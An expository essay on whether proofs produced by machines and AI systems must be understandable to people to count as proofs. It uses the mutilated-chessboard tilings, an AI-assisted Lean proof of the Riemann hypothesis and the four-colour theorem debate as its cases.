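# Human understandability as a standard for judging machine-generated mathematical proofs

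## What it means to understand a proof

A mathematical proof is an argument that shows conclusively that a mathematical statement is true. For most of the history of mathematics, people wrote proofs and other people checked them, and a person who had checked a proof usually had some idea of how it worked. AI systems now write proofs that software verifies step by step, and nobody can yet explain some of these proofs. Some mathematicians and philosophers hold that a proof must be intelligible to people to serve its purpose. Others hold that a reliable check is enough, and still others that understanding is the goal of mathematics but not the test of whether a theorem is true.

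A good deal of the argument turns on the word "understand", which people use for at least four different things.

### Theorems, proofs and the software that checks them

A theorem is a statement that somebody has proved, such as "there are infinitely many prime numbers." A proof is an argument for the statement. One statement can have many proofs, and a person can understand the statement without knowing any of them.

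*Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) sets out the strict definition of a proof that David Hilbert gave about a hundred years ago. A proof is a list of formal statements A₁, …, Aₙ. Every entry Aᵢ must either be an axiom of logic or follow from two earlier entries, Aⱼ and "Aⱼ implies Aᵢ". For example, if "it is raining" and "if it is raining, the street is wet" are already on the list, "the street is wet" can be added. A statement is provable if some such list ends with it, and checking the list takes patience but no insight.

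A formal proof is an argument written in a fixed logical language, where every step follows by an explicit rule. Hardly anyone writes mathematics that way by hand. Nesterov knows of no mathematician who has tried to submit an article whose proofs strictly followed Hilbert's system. Mathematicians write journal articles in prose and leave out whatever they expect the reader to fill in.

Proof assistants make formal proofs practical, and Lean is the one that matters most here. Rothgang (2026) explains in *Introduction to Mathlib* that a user imports the definitions and theorems she needs, writes her statement in Lean's language, and then writes the proof with the help of tactics, programs that write parts of it for her. Lean's kernel, a small core program, then checks the proof and accepts or rejects each step. According to Lean's reference manual, the kernel does nothing else, and everything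 a tactic produces has to pass through it, so a bug in a tactic can't make Lean unsound. *What is the kernel?*, an online guide to this part of Lean, adds that the kernel is small enough for outsiders to write their own version and re-check proofs independently, though it warns that this takes substantial work.

Lean users usually build on Mathlib, a shared library, rather than start from bare axioms. By Rothgang's count, Mathlib held about 285,000 theorems and 135,000 definitions in August 2026, many of them generated automatically by software. About 770 people had contributed to it. Sixty reviewers checked their work, and 28 of those reviewers could accept contributions.

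Human reviewers are still needed when the kernel checks everything, because the kernel only confirms that a proof proves the given formal statement, not that the statement is the one people had in mind. Macbeth's *Proofs and the tools they use* (2025) points to a problem from the 1962 International Mathematical Olympiad that is stated wrongly in miniF2F, a collection of test problems for AI provers. A system could give a valid proof of the wrong version, and Lean could accept it, without the original problem being solved. For the same reason, when an AI-assisted Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis (a famous conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed) appeared in November 2026, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the statement and the proof separately.

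### The chessboard with two corners missing

Cutting two diagonally opposite corner squares off an 8×8 chessboard leaves 62 squares. Can 31 dominoes, each the size of two neighbouring squares, cover them exactly?

Thirty-one dominoes can't cover a chessboard with two opposite corners removed, and the usual proof is very short. Opposite corners have the same colour, so the cut board has 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. A domino always covers one square of each colour, so covering the board with 31 dominoes would require 31 squares of each.

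A computer can reach the same answer without using the colours. The square next to a missing corner has only two neighbours left, so there are two ways to cover it. The program tries one of them, moves on to another uncovered square, tries each way of covering that, and backs up whenever it gets stuck. If every branch fails, no covering exists. The record of this search is a valid proof. Someone who read all of it would know that the dominoes don't fit, but would have no explanation except that every attempt failed.

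The difference is much greater on larger boards. A SAT solver is a program that decides whether a collection of yes/no conditions can all hold at once. This puzzle has one yes/no variable for every position a domino could take, and the conditions, called clauses, require exactly one domino on each square. The solver derives new clauses until it reaches a contradiction. *Apply All, Prove Once* (Bryant, Battleman and Heule, 2026) reports that on a 20×20 board the solver Kissat produces a proof of more than 65 million clauses. The colouring proof for the 20×20 board differs from the 8×8 proof only in its numbers.

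The same experiments suggest that repetition rather than formality makes solver proofs opaque. Bryant and colleagues also built formal proofs by hand around the colouring idea. These proofs sweep across the board column by column, keeping a running count, modulo 3, of the mismatch between the two colours, and they stay under a million clauses up to boards of about 140×140. Allowing the proofs to state a lemma (a smaller result proved once and then used many times) raised that limit to 384×384, and from about 380×380 onward the proof is shorter than the formula that encodes the puzzle. The researchers describe solver proofs as completely flat, with the same pattern of reasoning repeated under different variable names, while mathematicians package such patterns into lemmas.

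### Four things "understandable" can mean, and to whom

The weakest standard for understanding a proof is that a person can follow each step. The 65-million-clause proof very nearly meets it. To check a typical new clause, a reader assumes it is false, works out what then follows from the existing clauses, and looks for a contradiction. A patient reader could learn to do this in an afternoon and could then check any one such step.

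She could not check all of them. A proof is surveyable if a person can take it in and check it as a whole. The colouring proof is surveyable, but Kissat's isn't, because it is too long and lacks any structure that would let a reader hold a part of it in mind as a unit.

A proof may also be expected to be explanatory, meaning that it shows why its theorem is true. This quality is harder to define than surveyability, and a short proof can lack it. Shmuel Winograd found another proof that the chessboard cannot be tiled. The top row has seven squares. Horizontal dominoes cover them in pairs, so an odd number of vertical dominoes must extend into the second row. That row has eight squares, an odd number of which are now covered, so an odd number of dominoes must also extend into the third row, and so on to the bottom. An odd number of vertical dominoes cross each of the seven boundaries between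 rows, so the total number of vertical dominoes is odd. By the same reasoning along the columns, the number of horizontal dominoes is also odd. The total must therefore be even, but the board needs 31 dominoes. The argument is easy to check and short enough to keep in mind all at once, but many readers will feel that it doesn't give them the reason the tiling is impossible, as the colouring proof did.

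Another board shows that the difference between the two proofs is more than a feeling. It is missing the first, third, fifth and seventh squares of the top row, which all have the same colour. That leaves 28 squares of that colour and 32 of the other, so the colouring proof still rules out a covering. Winograd's count shows that a covering would need an even number of vertical dominoes and an even number of horizontal ones. The board needs 30 dominoes, which is also even, so there is no contradiction. The colouring proof carries over because it uses the feature of the board that makes a covering impossible.

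In the most demanding sense, understanding a proof means being able to rebuild it, teach it, or use its idea elsewhere. For example, Federico Ardila and Richard Stanley, in *Tilings*, use a colouring argument, a standard tool, to show that 1×4 rectangles cannot tile a 10×10 board. They colour the diagonals in rotation with four colours, so that every rectangle covers one square of each colour. A tiling would therefore need 25 squares of each colour, but the board has 25, 26, 25 and 24. The usual two colours would not rule out a tiling, because every rectangle covers two squares of each and the board has fifty of each. Someone who has understood the domino proof has a fair chance of finding the argument with four colours, but nobody would find it by reading Kissat's output.

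Whether a proof is understandable in any of these senses depends on who is reading it. The general public can understand the colouring proof. Many proofs are understandable to most mathematicians but to hardly anyone else. Others are in practice understandable only to a few specialists. Rothgang mentions gaps in the published literature that only experts know about, so an outsider who reads the same pages gets stuck.

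Sometimes the understanding of a proof belongs to a group and not to any one member. Rothgang describes a project to write a formal proof of Carleson's theorem, a hard result about breaking functions into waves. The project had 28 contributors, many of them undergraduates or people from outside the field. Because Lean checked every piece, someone could fill in one part without understanding the rest. This is true to some extent in ordinary mathematics too, since no researcher can personally verify every result that new work relies on, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026). For the rest, she relies on testimony, believing results because others vouch for them.

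The least understood proofs are opaque ones, which are known to be correct but which nobody has explained. The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis was opaque when it appeared. Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the checks establish the statement without explaining the proof.

The same proof can be understandable to different groups of people, depending on what "understand" means. Almost anyone could follow one step of Kissat's refutation, but no one can survey the whole thing. Two people may therefore agree on every fact about the refutation and still argue over whether it is "understandable", because they mean different things by the word.

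### Understanding as grasping a plan

Philosophers have tried to say more exactly how understanding a proof differs from checking it. Henri Poincaré wrote in 1908 that most people are not satisfied when they have verified each step. They also want to know why the steps come in this order, and until they do, the steps seem to them "engendered by caprice". Hamami and Morris, in *Understanding in Mathematics*, start from that remark and propose a definition: a person understands a proof when she has been able to rationally reconstruct the plan behind it.

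They mean "plan" literally, as in planning a trip. Their example is the claim that n² + 3n is even for every whole number n. The plan starts with the intention to show this, which splits into three smaller ones: show it when n is even, show it when n is odd, and infer that it always holds. Each "show" splits further until only direct inferences remain. If n = 2k, the expression equals 2(2k² + 3k), and if n = 2k + 1, it equals 2(2k² + 5k + 2), so it is even in both cases. The plan forms a tree with the theorem at the root and single inferences at the tips.

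To reconstruct the plan, the reader has to recover the tree, so that she can say which goal each step serves. Hamami and Morris call this the tracking part. She also has to be able to make the choices herself and see why a sensible person with this goal would break it up in this way. This is the rationality part. In the example, this means knowing that splitting into even and odd cases is a standard move.

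Their main example shows how a reader can manage the tracking and still fail at the rationality. It is James McKay's very short 1959 proof of an old theorem about groups. A group is a set with a multiplication, an identity element, written 1, and an inverse for every element. The theorem is that if a finite group has n elements and a prime p divides n, then the number of solutions of xᵖ = 1 in the group is a multiple of p.

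McKay considers all lists of p elements whose product is 1. There are nᵖ⁻¹ of them, because the first p − 1 entries can be anything and the last must be the inverse of their product. Moving the first entry of such a list to the end gives another such list. If all the entries are equal, the move changes nothing. Otherwise, because p is prime, repeating the move gives exactly p different lists before returning to the first. So if r lists have all their entries equal, and the others form s sets of p, then r + sp = nᵖ⁻¹. Since p divides both nᵖ⁻¹ and sp, it divides r, which is the number of solutions of xᵖ = 1.

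A reader can check every line of the proof and still not see why anyone would think of those lists. On this account, she has failed to reproduce the first decision in the plan. Hamami and Morris say that she would see the reason from the case p = 2, which McKay himself describes before the proof. In the multiplication table of a group with an even number of elements, every row contains the identity exactly once, so the table contains an even number of 1s. If ab = 1 then ba = 1 as well, so the 1s off the diagonal come in mirror-image pairs. This leaves an even number of 1s on the diagonal, and these correspond to the solutions of x² = 1. The lists now look natural because they generalize the pairs from 2 to p, with moving an entry to the end in place of mirroring.

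One attraction of the account is that it makes understanding a matter of degree, and lets a reader say where hers runs out. She may have rebuilt most of the tree and be stuck at one branch. It also explains how a proof can be clear and baffling at once. Macbeth shows an inequality about the sides a, b, c of a triangle, from the 1983 Olympiad, which an AI system had proved in Lean at some length. Her replacement writes down the expression

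(a + b − c)(c + a − b)(c − a)² + (b + c − a)(a + b − c)(a − b)² + (c + a − b)(b + c − a)(b − c)²

and observes that it can't be negative. Expand it, halve it, and the inequality is there. She describes this style as hard to write but easy to read. Anyone who remembers school algebra can check the whole thing. Where the expression came from is another matter, and a reader who can't say has, in Hamami and Morris's terms, an incomplete grasp of the plan.

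The account leaves out why the theorem is true, which is not quite the same as why the proof goes the way it does. Anyone can rebuild the plan of Winograd's chessboard proof (count the vertical dominoes, count the horizontal ones, compare with 31) and still want to know why the theorem is true. Hamami and Morris claim only that understanding a proof is usually a precondition of understanding why the theorem holds. That seems right, but it is weaker than what many people want from a proof.

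Hamami and Morris also consider proofs that no one planned, such as those from AI systems, and say that a reader can treat such a proof as if a rational agent had planned it. Their example is a short proof by induction from a language model, which looks just like a student's. The approach works there because a sensible plan fits the text. For an enormous machine proof, people can only find out whether a sensible plan fits by trying to find one. The plan that fits Kissat's 65 million clauses is "try everything", which doesn't help a reader much.

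### True, proved, publishable, valuable

People who disagree about machine proofs are often answering different questions. One is whether a statement is true, which doesn't depend on whether anyone can prove it. Another is whether it has been proved. The other two are whether the proof is publishable, meaning that a journal ought to print it, and whether it is valuable, meaning that mathematicians are better off for having it.

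In ordinary mathematics, whether a result is correct and proved is often a separate question from whether its proof is valuable. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich told the Simons Foundation that a journal weighs two very separate things, whether the mathematics is correct and whether it is interesting, and that Lean evaluates only the first. Lean will certify that 17 + 18 = 35, but no journal would publish it. McKay's proof was of a theorem that was already a classic, so it didn't change whether the theorem was true or proved. The *American Mathematical Monthly* printed it anyway, and algebra textbooks still teach versions of it, because it is a better way to understand the result.

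Someone who says that a machine proof "isn't really a proof" may be disputing either its correctness or its value. In *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, Letovsky (2026) reports the worry that a large batch of proofs OpenAI had recently released provides no insight. That complaint is about the proofs' value, and perhaps about whether a journal should publish them. A Lean check can't settle it, and it has no bearing on whether the theorems are proved.

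## The Riemann hypothesis proof of November 2026

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and Claude, the company's AI model, had proved the Riemann hypothesis. He published the proof only as Lean code. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day, when nobody, including Alpöge, could explain it from start to finish.

The Riemann zeta function encodes the prime numbers. The Riemann hypothesis is the claim that all the function's zeros (the inputs at which it equals zero) have real part 1/2, apart from the "trivial" ones at −2, −4, −6 and so on. This is equivalent to the claim that the number of primes up to x never differs from its expected value by much more than the square root of x.

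For example, there are 78,498 primes below a million. The standard estimate is about 78,628, which is off by 130, less than the square root of a million (1,000).

Yates (2026) writes in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that mathematicians had already proved hundreds of results of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then…", and that the new proof turned all of these into theorems. Nobody has to understand the proof to use it this way. *Sharp tails for arguments of Dirichlet L-functions* (2026), a number theory paper from the same month, already cites Alpöge's theorems by their names in his code. By 29 November, Cook (2026) had reported progress on a still more general statement in *Progress toward proving the Extended Riemann Hypothesis*.

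### What Alpöge released

The announcement was a four-page note with a link to the code. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that volunteers who unpacked the archive found 175,187 files containing about 17 million lines and around 819,000 theorems and lemmas. They found no comments, which programmers normally leave in code to tell other people what a passage is for.

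*The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an online map of the archive, shows that the claim fits into two of the files. One states four propositions about Dirichlet L-functions, which are related to the zeta function and are used to study primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15 and so on. The other proves those four propositions and Mathlib's own version of the Riemann hypothesis by citing results from the remaining 175,185 files. A mathematician can read both files in a few minutes and know exactly what Alpöge and Claude proved, but finding her way around the rest is much harder. One volunteer tried to match the steps in Alpöge's note to places in the code by searching it for names and reading parts of it, and had to mark some of the matches as weak.

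Alpöge gave two reasons for not publishing a written proof. He hadn't yet mastered large parts of the argument, and he said the prose version he had drafted with Claude was more than 250,000 pages long. He called it "slop", slang for bad AI-generated text, and thought it would be wrong to post it. Maier reports that the mathematician Thomas Bloom was more surprised by the page count than by the claim to have proved the hypothesis.

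The page count was partly a stunt. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge wrote on X the following Monday that the figure was a "joke". He had decided that he couldn't produce anything readable, so he had gone for length. Landymore puts the real figure at about 60,000 pages, but that number rests on a jokey social media post, and nobody else can check it because Alpöge hasn't released the text. The exact count makes little practical difference, since someone who read twenty pages a day would need more than eight years to read 60,000.

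Torres cites the journalist Konstantin Kakaes, who contrasted this proof, which took Claude months of back and forth with an expert, with the 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of them from a single prompt. In Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, Kakaes adds that the result seems to have needed the expertise of the person guiding Claude. Alpöge, who announced the proof, chose the direction and recognised the situation in which the idea might work, but then lost sight of the details. He wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", so the proof was partly opaque even to him.

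### Stepanov's method and a chain of theta lifts

Alpöge's note describes the mathematics in fragments, and experts could understand little of them. One told Quanta Magazine that the note "reads like it was written by an insane person" and that only the Lean code made it worth taking seriously. Still, two fragments give some idea of where the proof comes from.

The proof derives from Stepanov's method, which addresses an analogue of the Riemann hypothesis about counting solutions to equations in a finite number system. For example, take y² = x³ + x + 1 modulo 101, where only remainders after division by 101 matter. One would expect about 101 solutions, and under this analogue the true number differs from that by at most twice the square root of 101, so it lies between 81 and 121. Helmut Hasse proved this for equations like the one above in the 1930s, and in the 1940s André Weil used deep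 algebraic geometry to extend it to a much wider class. In 1969 Sergei Stepanov found an elementary proof for a large family of such equations.

Stepanov's trick is to build a polynomial that is not zero everywhere but vanishes several times over at every x that gives a solution. For example, a polynomial of degree 300 has at most 300 zeros, counting repeats. If it vanishes five times over at each of these values of x, there can be at most 60 of them. The repeats, which mathematicians call multiplicity, make the bound sharp.

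Multiplicity is hard to find over the ordinary whole numbers. To test whether a polynomial vanishes twice at a point, one checks whether its derivative also vanishes there, but a whole number such as 12 has no obvious derivative. The second fragment addresses this problem. An automorphic form is a highly symmetric function, loosely analogous to the sine wave, which looks the same after every shift by 2π. A theta lift turns an automorphic form with one group of symmetries into an automorphic form with another. According to Maier, Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea of imitating multiplicity with a long chain of these lifts. The chain grows like the square root of the length of the sum over primes, so a sum over the primes up to a million would take roughly a thousand lifts.

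That gives a reader a rough idea of what the lifts are for, but not of why they work.

### The outline in three parts

People who had started from the code published a clearer outline within a day. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated online atlas, divides the proof into 14 components and summarizes them in three steps.

The first step is a bound on certain sums over primes. A simple version of such a sum is

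G(y) = Σ Λ(n)(y/n − 1) − y log y + (1 + γ)y,

where n runs from 1 to y. Here Λ(n) is log p if n is a power of a prime p, and 0 otherwise, and γ is Euler's constant, about 0.577. The sum adds up contributions from the primes, and the other two terms take away most of what one would expect it to be. At y = 10 the sum is about 9.11 and G(10) is about 1.86. The Riemann hypothesis requires G(y) to stay close to log 2π, which is about 1.84, with an error of at most about 0.046 times the square root of y. The atlas plots the values up to ten million.

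The proof builds combinations of sums similar to G, rather than bounding G directly, and shows that they stay below x^(1/2 + 9ε), where ε can be arbitrarily small. The bound holds at every point x of a long window, from some number Y to Y^(3/2), and there are such windows for arbitrarily large Y. It is only an upper bound, so it doesn't limit how low the sums go.

The second step uses this ceiling to rule out zeros to the right of the line. Roughly, a zero with real part 0.6 would make the sums swing up and down by an amount that grows like x^0.6. When x is 10²⁰, x^0.6 is 10¹², while the ceiling is not much above 10¹⁰. An upward swing would eventually exceed the ceiling inside one of the windows. The rigorous version uses a Mellin transform, which converts the sum into a new function that blows up at a point corresponding to the zero.

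The third step is short. As Riemann knew, the zeros come in mirror-image pairs on either side of the line with real part 1/2. If there are none on the right, there are none on the left, so they all lie on the line.

The atlas project also had Lean check the second and third steps separately, assuming the ceiling. This shows that the logic of the outline is right and leaves nearly all the difficulty in the first step, which uses the theta lifts and several other large pieces of modern number theory. Torres reports that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio said the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last fifty years. Terence Tao ranked three AI-assisted results announced that day by how well people had digested them, and he put this one last. Unlike this one, the other two, about the equations of fluid flow, came with something to read.

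Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, a leading figure in formal proof, told The Register on 24 November, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*). By then the three-step outline had been public for several days. In a sense, it does explain why there are no zeros off the line, since they would push the sums above the ceiling. But that explanation depends on the ceiling, and nobody could say why there is one.

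### Making the code shorter

Alpöge predicted that others would massively simplify the argument, perhaps at once. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expected distilling its ideas to take years. Events in the following week gave some support to both predictions.

*News from the front lines of AI disruption* (Dehaye, 2026) tracked the length of the code, which started at 17,507,967 lines on 20 November. By 26 November, volunteers in the Lean community and their AI tools had cut it by about a fifth, to 13,737,791 lines. They made thousands of small edits, at peaks of 460 an hour.

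A rewrite shortened the proof much more. On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude, posted a new Lean proof of the same five theorems. Its "readable edition" had 477,927 lines when the community imported it; the trimmed original was 29 times as long. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, also reports a compact edition of about 76,000 lines, but he puts the readable edition at only about 300,000. He and Dehaye must have counted differently or counted different versions.

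On either count, the edition for human readers is several times longer than the compact one. A shorter proof isn't necessarily easier, so line counts are only a loose guide to how far the proof has been digested. But they do show how much of the original was padding, and a reader would have spent most of her time on it.

Then progress stalled. By the morning of 27 November the community had merged more than 2,000 further edits, but the readable edition had grown slightly, to 480,238 lines. The number of definitions and results that the final theorem depends on had fallen by only 1.5 per cent. Dehaye, who has worked on the zeta function, thinks the effort is stuck in a local minimum, where no small change helps and only a new idea would. He also says he still wouldn't find the shortened proof elegant. At one point it relies on a positive number without working out its value. This is logically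 valid, but a mathematician would like to know the value, or at least why it doesn't matter.

At forty lines to a page, the 480,000-line version fills 12,000 pages, and even the compact edition fills about 1,900.

### Writing the argument out for people

On 21 November, one day after the release, Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, posted a 164-page guide to the proof in ordinary mathematical prose. The next day he posted a 265-page version. He wrote the guide with the help of three AI systems and calls it a working draft. It covers only the zeta function and leaves out the more general theorems.

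Rubinstein derives the Riemann hypothesis from three statements. He proves two of them from published theorems. Both are estimates about Dirichlet characters, which are repeating patterns of numbers that pick out primes with particular remainders. The third, which he calls the main inequality, is an upper bound for a weighted sum over prime powers and serves the same purpose as the ceiling in the atlas. He reduces it to thirteen numbered hypotheses in classical language but proves none of them outright, so he has not proved the main inequality. The second version works out in full the simplest case, which comes from the lemniscate, a curve shaped like a figure eight. The draft also lists what he still has to write up.

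The Lean proof is complete, but the written account leaves thirteen hypotheses unproved. It breaks the question of why the main inequality holds into thirteen smaller ones. That is better than one enormous question, but readers can't yet find the answers in the same document.

The newest exposition, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026), dates from 2 December and gives a short derivation of the hypothesis, building on Sernau's shorter code and Rubinstein's guide. It starts from a one-sided average of a weighted sum over inert primes, which are primes that don't split into smaller factors in a chosen larger number system. (If one allows the square root of −1, for instance, 3 is inert, but 5 splits into (2 + i)(2 − i).) Holtz takes the average only at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81, 256 and so on, which are enough to detect any zero to the right of the line.

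However, the contribution of such a zero might cancel out of the sum, making the sum uninformative. Holtz deals with this by adjusting the signs in the sum. A known inequality, the quadratic large sieve, guarantees that the contribution does not cancel for some choice of signs.

The arithmetic bound remains to be derived. Holtz restates the estimate that the derivation still needs in a tidier form, on a single space, but says explicitly that the paper doesn't derive the bound on its main arithmetic part. Despite the title, the hardest part of the proof still existed only in Lean.

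### What people could explain by 2 December

Anyone who has taken a course in complex analysis can understand the theorem's statement. The last step of the proof, the reflection, is about as easy to follow.

Number theorists could also explain the step from the one-sided bound to the absence of zeros, in all four senses of understanding. They could follow the argument, and it is short enough to survey. It is explanatory because it shows what would go wrong if there were a zero off the line. Holtz's derivation suggests that they could also rebuild the argument, because the derivation reaches the same conclusion from an average at fourth powers, whereas the atlas has a bound at every point of a window.

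The arithmetic bound was still opaque, even to number theorists. People understood it only in the weakest sense, that someone who knows Lean could follow any single step. Nobody had published an account that a reader could survey or explained why the bound holds. Hamami and Morris would ask whether a reader can reconstruct the plan of the proof, and here she could reconstruct only its upper levels. She would know that the proof needs an upper bound and that chains of theta lifts are supposed to supply it. With Rubinstein's draft she could also divide the task into thirteen smaller ones and see how the argument works for the lemniscate, but for the general case she would have to go back to the code.

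## The view that a proof must be intelligible to people

Some philosophers and mathematicians think that a proof must be intelligible to people. If Lean code showed that the Riemann hypothesis is true, they could accept the result and still deny that the code is a proof in the full sense. Hilbert's definition of a proof, which Nesterov sets out, doesn't mention readers, so anyone who wants to add them to the definition has to explain why.

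One argument for this view starts with PYTHIAGORA, an imaginary oracle discussed in *Mathematics in the age of the reproduction of intelligence* (2026) that can settle whether any mathematical statement is true. If proofs served only to find out what is true, mathematicians with such an oracle could type in their conjectures and stop proving things. They probably wouldn't stop, since they often look for new proofs of theorems they already know. Nor would anybody call the oracle's "yes" a proof, however reliable it was. A proof must therefore provide something besides a reliable answer, and on this view it provides an argument that people can understand.

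### Wittgenstein's demand

Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote in his *Remarks on the Foundations of Mathematics* that "a mathematical proof must be surveyable". Felix Mühlhölzer explains in *A mathematical proof must be surveyable* (2006) that Wittgenstein meant that people can reproduce a proof with certainty, in the way they reproduce a picture.

Wittgenstein argued against the logicists, who wanted to base arithmetic on pure logic, by considering proofs too long to check by eye. Suppose somebody writes numbers as rows of strokes, so that 3 is |||. Anyone can copy a proof that 2 + 3 = 5 in this notation and see that the copy is right. But nobody can tell a row of a million strokes from a row of a million and one by looking. A reader would have to count them, using ordinary decimal numbers. If people need ordinary arithmetic to check the logicists' enormous proofs, those proofs can hardly be the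 basis of arithmetic.

It is less clear what Wittgenstein would have made of a machine proof. In *Surveyability and mathematical certainty*, Büttner (2017) takes the demand for surveyability as a condition for calling something a "proof": people must be able to agree, by observation alone, whether it has the right structure. Seventeen million lines of code would not meet that condition. But Büttner adds that the demand doesn't describe how people actually use the word, and the history of the four-colour theorem supports this. Juliet Floyd reads Wittgenstein more mildly in *Wittgenstein, Turing, and "Surveyability"*. On her account, he didn't deny that every proof has a formal counterpart, and he shared with Frege and Hilbert the idea that mathematicians must be able to communicate their proofs.

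A Lean file easily meets the standard if a proof only has to be exactly reproducible, since anyone can copy the file perfectly and run it again. It fails only if a person must be able to recognise the copy by eye. Wittgenstein died in 1951 and never had to choose between these two requirements.

### The four-colour theorem

Surveyability became a subject of debate because of the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough for any flat map if neighbouring countries must have different colours. Wilson (2016), in *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem*, traces the question to 1852, when Francis Guthrie was colouring the counties of England. Alfred Kempe, a barrister, published an elegant proof in 1879, but Percy Heawood found a fatal gap in it eleven years later.

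Kempe's strategy remained usable despite his mistake. If some maps need five colours, at least one of them has as few countries as possible. A configuration is a small arrangement of countries. It is reducible if one can always extend a four-colouring of the rest of the map to cover it, perhaps after swapping some colours. A smallest five-colour map can't contain a reducible configuration, because four colours would then be enough for the whole map. A list of configurations is unavoidable if every map contains at least one of them, so an unavoidable list of reducible configurations proves the theorem. Kempe's list had four entries, single countries with two, three, four or five sides, but his argument that the five-sided one was reducible was wrong.

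A person can do some of this work on paper. In 1904, Paul Wernicke proved that if exactly three countries meet at every corner of a map and every country has at least five sides, then some five-sided country touches another five-sided country or a six-sided one. Heinrich Heesch later invented a method called discharging, which gives a neat proof.

Suppose Wernicke was wrong about some map, so that every neighbour of a five-sided country has seven or more sides. We assign each country with k sides a charge of 6 − k. By Euler's formula, the charges add up to 12. We then transfer 1/5 from each five-sided country to each of its neighbours. Five-sided countries drop from 1 to 0, and six-sided countries stay at 0. A seven-sided country starts at −1, so it would need at least six five-sided neighbours to end above 0. Two of those neighbours would then have to touch each other, which our assumption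 rules out. An eight-sided country starts at −2 and gains at most 8/5, and larger countries end even lower. So no country has a positive charge, yet the charges still add up to 12, which is impossible.

Wernicke's case needs one rule for moving charge, whereas Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken, at the University of Illinois, needed 487. They went through about 10,000 neighbourhoods of countries by hand and used about 1,200 hours of computer time to test some 2,000 configurations for reducibility.

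To test a configuration, the program goes through the ways of colouring the ring of countries around it. The ring around one famous configuration, a diamond of four five-sided countries, has six countries and 31 essentially different colourings. Sixteen of these extend directly to the diamond, and the other fifteen do after some colours are swapped. A ring of fourteen countries has 199,291 colourings. Appel and Haken estimated that someone working forty hours a week would need about five years to check the output for one of the harder configurations.

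Appel and Haken announced their proof of the four-color theorem in July 1976 with a list of 1,936 configurations. By the time they published it in 1977, they had removed repeats and cut the list to 1,482. Haken lectured on the proof in Toronto that first summer, to what one report called polite applause. Many mathematicians disliked the use of a computer and hoped for a shorter proof. Others complained that the proof explained nothing, and the mathematician Ian Stewart called the answer "a kind of monstrous coincidence".

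*Proofs Versus Experiments* (Secco and Pereira, 2017) repeats Appel's memory of another early lecture, where listeners over forty couldn't believe that a proof by computer was correct, while those under forty couldn't believe that a proof with 700 pages of hand calculation was.

The younger listeners had a point. When Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas tried to work through Appel and Haken's proof in the 1990s, they gave up after a week. According to Wilson, they worried most about the part done by hand, because nobody had independently checked all of it. They instead made their own proof, with 633 configurations and 32 discharging rules, and used a computer for both halves. Anyone could rerun the computation at home in a few hours. Quanta Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof* (2026) reports that mathematicians accepted this version immediately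 when it came out in 1997.

Georges Gonthier then had the proof assistant Coq verify about 60,000 lines of formal proof. Wilson dates this check to September 2004, while others usually date it to 2005, when Gonthier wrote it up. In his *Letter to Mathematical Intelligencer* (1986), the computer scientist John McCarthy had asked for something like this, a single run of a program that a proof checker had shown to be correct. He thought that making the proof "more elegant, intelligible and convincing" would take more computing.

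He was right about "convincing", but there has been less progress on "intelligible". A team including Carsten Thomassen and Mikkel Thorup posted a new computer proof in March 2026, with a list of 8,202 configurations. The extra configurations allow a much faster way to colour maps, in which the number of steps for n countries grows like n log n rather than n². Thomassen told Quanta that he would still like a proof without a computer, which will need a new idea. Wilson notes that any list of Appel and Haken's kind must include a configuration with at least twelve countries in its ring, and a ring of twelve already has 22,144 colourings.

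### Tymoczko's argument, and Teller's reply

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that Appel and Haken's proof of the four-color theorem (4CT) had changed mathematics. As Secco and Pereira reconstruct his argument, he starts from the idea that traditional proofs convince people, can be surveyed by people, and can in principle be written out formally. Appel and Haken's proof convinces people, and one could formalize it. But nobody could verify its calculations in a lifetime, so it isn't surveyable. Tymoczko wrote that "No mathematician has seen a proof of the 4CT."

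Tymoczko says that confidence in the computers fills the gap. This confidence is based on evidence about hardware, programming and past performance, and is the same sort that a physicist has in a telescope. Running the program therefore amounts to an experiment, and accepting the theorem on this basis lets experiments into mathematics and changes the meaning of "proof".

Mathematicians would then have to revise four familiar beliefs: that they know every theorem a priori, by reasoning alone; that mathematics has no empirical content; that it relies on proofs where science relies on experiments; and that its theorems are more certain than anything in natural science.

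Tymoczko also told a story about Martian mathematicians and a genius among them named Simon. Simon first proves theorems in the normal way, but later he begins to write that a proof is too long to include and that he has verified it himself. The others can reconstruct only some of his results, but his record is so good that "Simon says" becomes an accepted step in Martian proofs. Tymoczko thought that appealing to a computer was much like appealing to Simon.

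Paul Teller replied in 1980 that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of a proof. In Teller's view, people need surveyability to find out whether a proof is correct, but it isn't part of what a proof is. If a computer uses the same methods of proof as people, it produces a proof in the old sense, and a worry about errors is a worry about whether that proof is correct. Teller pointed out that if he couldn't follow a good mathematician's complicated proof, nobody would conclude that it was a proof in a different sense of the word.

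A defender of Tymoczko can say that the good mathematician at least follows her own proof, so someone understands the reasons that everyone else relies on, whereas nobody follows the four-colour calculations. This is a real difference, but it concerns who understands the proof, which is Teller's point. Simon's case is also worse than the computer's, though the story makes this hard to see. Simon leaves nothing for anyone to inspect, whereas Appel and Haken published their configurations and others could write their own programs to test them.

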